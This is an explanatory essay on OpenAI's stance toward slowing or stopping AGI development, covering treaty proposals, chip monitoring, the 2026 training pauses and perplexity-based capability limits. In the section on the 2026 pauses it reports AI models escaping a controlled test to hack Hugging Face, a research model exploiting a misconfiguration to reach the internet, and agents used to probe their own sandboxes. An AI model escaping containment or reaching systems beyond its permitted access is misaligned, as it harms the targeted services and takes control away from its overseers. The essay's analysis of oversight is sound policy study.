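OpenAI was still hopeful about inspection because tracking compute and energy "could go a long way". A few paragraphs later, it wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance. These views are hard to reconcile. An authority that inspects every project above a threshold must first find them all, including the secret ones, which is most of the work of enforcing a ban. A government that can hide a data centre from people enforcing a ban can also hide it from inspectors.

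OpenAI could answer that fewer people would try to evade inspections than a ban. A company that can build powerful AI legally under an inspectorate, and keep most of the profit, has little reason to work in secret. A ban leaves anyone who wants the technology with no legal way to get it. A project that evaded a ban might also have no competitors, while one that evaded inspectors would still have to compete with legal projects that may be ahead of it.

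The claim about surveillance fails despite these real differences. An inspectorate must be able to refuse a system it finds unsafe, and a refusal would stop that developer. In the same post, OpenAI also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year, with the new authority backing the agreement. Enforcing that limit would take much the same monitoring as enforcing a ban on any growth.

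### A draft treaty for a halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, describe what the monitoring might involve. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The ban would forbid retraining some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

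The coalition would enforce these limits by monitoring AI chips. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, power consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Outside a monitored facility, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

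By a rough calculation, 16 chips might be tolerable now but not later. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to perform 10²². If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²² in a little over five years. Anyone with half a million dollars could then get it in 18 days without telling anyone.

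Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They would therefore restrict research on algorithms and check on researchers through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

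This is global surveillance, so OpenAI's phrase has some basis. But it would apply only to data centres and a small profession, and most people would never notice it. Something much closer to mass surveillance would become necessary only if the research continued.

The strongest reason for OpenAI to oppose the treaty is that it must work for a long time, possibly decades, and its authors admit they can't be sure it would. They worry about secret state projects and new methods that need far less compute. Once AI can do much of the work of AI research, they expect to need more invasive controls, on the use of AI as well as its training. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI is close to that point. The treaty would also allow countries to go beyond sanctions and disrupt a project that defies the ban, which could be very dangerous between nuclear powers. That danger would have been a good reason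 for OpenAI to call stopping "risky".

### Technologies that societies held back

A workable treaty can still fail if nobody wants it. In her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the assumption that nobody would want one. She listed valuable technologies that societies had slowed or abandoned, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and some kinds of medical research. She found genetic modification of humans especially striking because it might make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, even without a treaty.

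Grace also questioned whether AI is so tempting. A technology that is likely to kill its owner has little economic value to the owner, so a government that believed the warnings would have no reason to race. On this view, how hard people try to build superintelligence will depend on how dangerous they think it is as well as on the size of the upsides.

Grace's examples show that a profitable technology can be stopped. They are weaker evidence that AI can be, because most of them involved technologies whose rewards were slow or uncertain, while AI's arrive within months. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because they offer an obvious military advantage, and the world has limited the number of countries that own them without getting rid of them. Grace's evidence supports slowing AI down much better than it supports stopping it permanently.

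### The argument from China

OpenAI's post of May 2023 referred only to a growing number of "actors" and did not mention China. Altman was more specific about the rival in *Who will control the future of AI?*, an article in The Washington Post in July 2024. He described a choice between a world in which America and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. In a passage reproduced by OODA Loop (2024), he warned that if such governments took the lead, they would force foreign companies to hand over user data and would develop new ways of spying and new cyberweapons.

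Lehane made the same case in his submission of March 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released R1, a reasoning model about as good as several American ones, and Lehane took this as proof that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI then used the threat to ask for relief from state AI laws and a clear right to train on copyrighted material. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted that OpenAI had been lobbying for such policies before DeepSeek became well known. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's motives, but China might still be catching up.

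The argument that rivals would catch up is strong against America stopping alone, and even supporters of a halt accept it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused unilaterally, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But the argument is weak against a joint halt, the third option that Altman ruled out. A defender of OpenAI would reply that a joint halt favours whichever side is better at keeping secrets, and that journalists and whistleblowers make cheating harder in a democracy. Inspectors with access to the chips would reduce China's advantage in secrecy, if China let them in.

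OpenAI has itself recommended some of the tools that a treaty to stop AGI development would need. Lehane asked the US government to keep advanced chips out of China and to speed up the development of "hardware-enabled mechanisms", security controls built into the chips. Scher and colleagues want similar mechanisms to verify that nobody is training a forbidden model. If America can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, it has made a good start on tracking them for a treaty.

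### Washington in 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. In November, according to Reason magazine, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

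President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in the month that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. The two agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and to coordinate efforts to keep it safe, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The agreement falls far short of a halt, but Scher and colleagues would also begin their staged plan with transparency and confidence-building between governments.

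Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that America was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. For now, his refusal is a bigger obstacle to a stop than any difficulty in finding hidden chips. His claim about China is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's warning about a narrow lead. If America really is far ahead, it can pause for longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues allow without losing its lead.

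## When OpenAI says development should slow or pause

OpenAI has argued against stopping AGI development, but it always accepted that development might need to slow down under certain conditions. For years these conditions had little effect on the company, because it didn't think anyone had met them. In 2026 it twice paused training of its most capable models, and by November it was asking its rivals to agree on limits.

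### The conditions OpenAI set

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it might one day stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead, because it feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise is hard to apply when several developers are about equally close to AGI. If three companies each have a 60 percent chance of building it within two years, it's not clear which should help which. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether a competitor was careful enough to deserve its help.

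In 2023 OpenAI added conditions for the whole field. Developers would limit the growth of compute, slow down together at critical junctures and cap yearly gains in capability. Altman also wanted public standards for when a developer should end a training run.

In November 2025, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*) and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached AI that can improve itself. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could coordinate global action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They thought that without one, developers would find it hard to resist the pressures of commercial and national competition.

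In the same plan, they made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals and predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. They may be right that alignment work needs such a system, but it is also the system most likely to make a slowdown necessary.

OpenAI didn't specify in any of these texts what would show that it was time to slow down, but it was more definite about its own models. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for dangerous capabilities, bars OpenAI from releasing a model at the "High" level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, though a board committee supervises their decisions.

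### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately halted some uses of frontier models on its research computers, mainly those that let a model run code or reach the internet.

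OpenAI had a second reason for caution by August 7, because an upcoming model, Astra, had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

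OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI mentioned no pause in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

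The company also set up a system for much shorter pauses. Automated monitors watch models that use tools during training and testing, and page staff when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the work it covers. Anthropic saw no need to pause its own training at that point, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

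OpenAI had introduced the finished model, GPT-6 Astra, by September. That month, an internal research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. This time the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It announced the halt on September 25.

Press accounts differ on why OpenAI paused training. Condon, writing for the Associated Press on September 26, noted that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. In October the company attributed the pause to the research model's escape, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The escape was probably the cause, and the disclosure may help explain the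 timing of the announcement.

| | July and August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Break-in at Hugging Face, then concern about Astra | Research model gained internet access |
| What OpenAI halted | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and some research uses of frontier models | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| Condition for resuming | Stronger isolation and monitoring, plus more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Confidence that it had "additional safeguards" |
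| Length | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | About six days from the announcement, ending October 1 |

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported separately on October 22 that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

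These were real pauses, prompted by a discovery rather than a schedule. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that he would accept pauses of this kind. OpenAI now expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear.

But OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and then judged for itself whether it had met them. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework for this, and it resumed training three days later.

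### Pacing, in Altman's sense

Pressure to slow down also came from inside the companies. The July 2026 open letter on pacing the frontier eventually had 1,134 signers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

By late September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both called for a slowdown. Pachocki also called for one in an essay, which Outlook Business covered in *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. He argued that AI laboratories could not deal with the risks alone and needed common safety standards and closer cooperation with governments. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

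In all of this, OpenAI supported pacing development but not stopping it. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, OpenAI asked for national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. It listed the automated AI researcher among its own goals, along with "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". OpenAI therefore expected AI to help improve itself and wanted rules for how this happened.

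The American government offered much less than Altman had asked for. On September 29, while OpenAI's training was still paused, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

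In November Altman said that human control over the future must remain a fundamental condition of AI development, according to webindia123's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). In an interview on November 18 he said that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. He and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

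### The two principles of November 30

On November 30 Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future. They thought every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

They proposed two principles for shared standards:

1. There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow.
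2. Before passing each successive threshold of capability, a developer should have to demonstrate that it has sufficient safeguards.

The first principle goes beyond alignment. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, researchers could solve the alignment problem and still have a reason not to build the most capable system they could.

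This does not contradict what OpenAI wrote in 2023, since a company can call stopping superintelligence risky and difficult and still prefer to stop in some circumstances. But because the new statement lets developers pass a threshold only with sufficient safeguards, OpenAI in effect concedes that it would be better never to build superintelligence if nobody ever finds a way to keep control of it. The people who signed the 2023 pause letter had asked for something similar.

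### How perplexity works

Developers need a way to measure when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for perplexity eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average.

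Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the log-perplexity is their average, 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other columns follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

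| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before they pass it. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse as models approach the next range of scores. He also thinks another rapid series of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, so developers may not have long to agree.

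A limit on perplexity has one large advantage over a limit on compute. As training methods improve, developers can train more capable models within a fixed compute limit. A perplexity limit applies to the result of training, so better methods only let a developer reach it sooner. A commenter from METR made much the same point in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

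It also has serious faults. It measures only pretraining, which Mowshowitz thinks misses at least half the picture. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being nearly three years apart, because most of the progress came from reasoning and other later training. If governments had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023, OpenAI could probably have built GPT-5.2 without reaching it, although the limit might have ruled out GPT-4.5, a larger model that came between them and scored better. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal are therefore very important, but he hasn't settled what they would be.

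Comparing developers is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with values of −ln(p) that add up to 76 for each. A model that splits the text into 100 tokens scores 0.76, while one that splits it into 120 scores 0.63, so only the second appears to have passed a limit of 0.68.

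Dividing by the number of characters would solve that problem, but the companies would also need a common test text that none of them had used in training. OpenAI measured its published scores on its internal code, so its rivals cannot run the same test.

Nobody knows which score is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which capabilities will come next. A limit would need a safety margin to allow for this uncertainty, and developers in a hurry will want to keep that margin small.

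### Limits without a number

Constantin pointed out that OpenAI did not say on November 30 where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. The education researcher Stephen Downes called OpenAI's statement a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

He is right that nobody could break the limits in their current form. But Pachocki described what a usable limit would contain, and he published OpenAI's scores as a first step, even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for this and called on Anthropic and Google to do the same.

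The lack of an enforcer is more worrying, because OpenAI had a better answer in 2023, when it proposed an international inspectorate. Faisal noted that Altman and Brockman did not mention government involvement in November, while Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation hours earlier. A voluntary limit is weakest when a company is about to pass it, because that is when the company has the most to gain from doing so.

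OpenAI is also asking for limits while competing as hard as any other developer. In the same statement, it praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. It defends this position by arguing that a cautious developer falls behind when others continue, so the rules must be shared. It said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

This defence is reasonable but incomplete. The leading developers were only about four months apart in late 2025, and OpenAI paused in August while Anthropic did not. But the need for shared rules doesn't explain why OpenAI has named no limit. It could publish a score and promise not to pass it if certain rivals promised the same. If they refused, OpenAI would be free to carry on and would have lost nothing by offering. Altman has also said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do (Stanciuc,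 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). If he means it, there should be some limit that OpenAI would respect even if its rivals did not.

Anthropic took a more concrete step on the day of OpenAI's statement. As Faisal reported, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks to make them safer.

This delay is set at six weeks, whereas OpenAI's proposed limits have no number. But it applies only to Anthropic. If Anthropic made no progress during those six weeks and a rival four months behind kept working at its usual pace, the rival would close about a third of the gap. Other developers would reach dangerous capabilities no later than they would have without the delay.

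A pause can still be worthwhile if a company uses it to repair faults before they do harm, as OpenAI did in September. But a company that wants to give the world more time to prepare for superintelligence can do very little by pausing if other companies don't.
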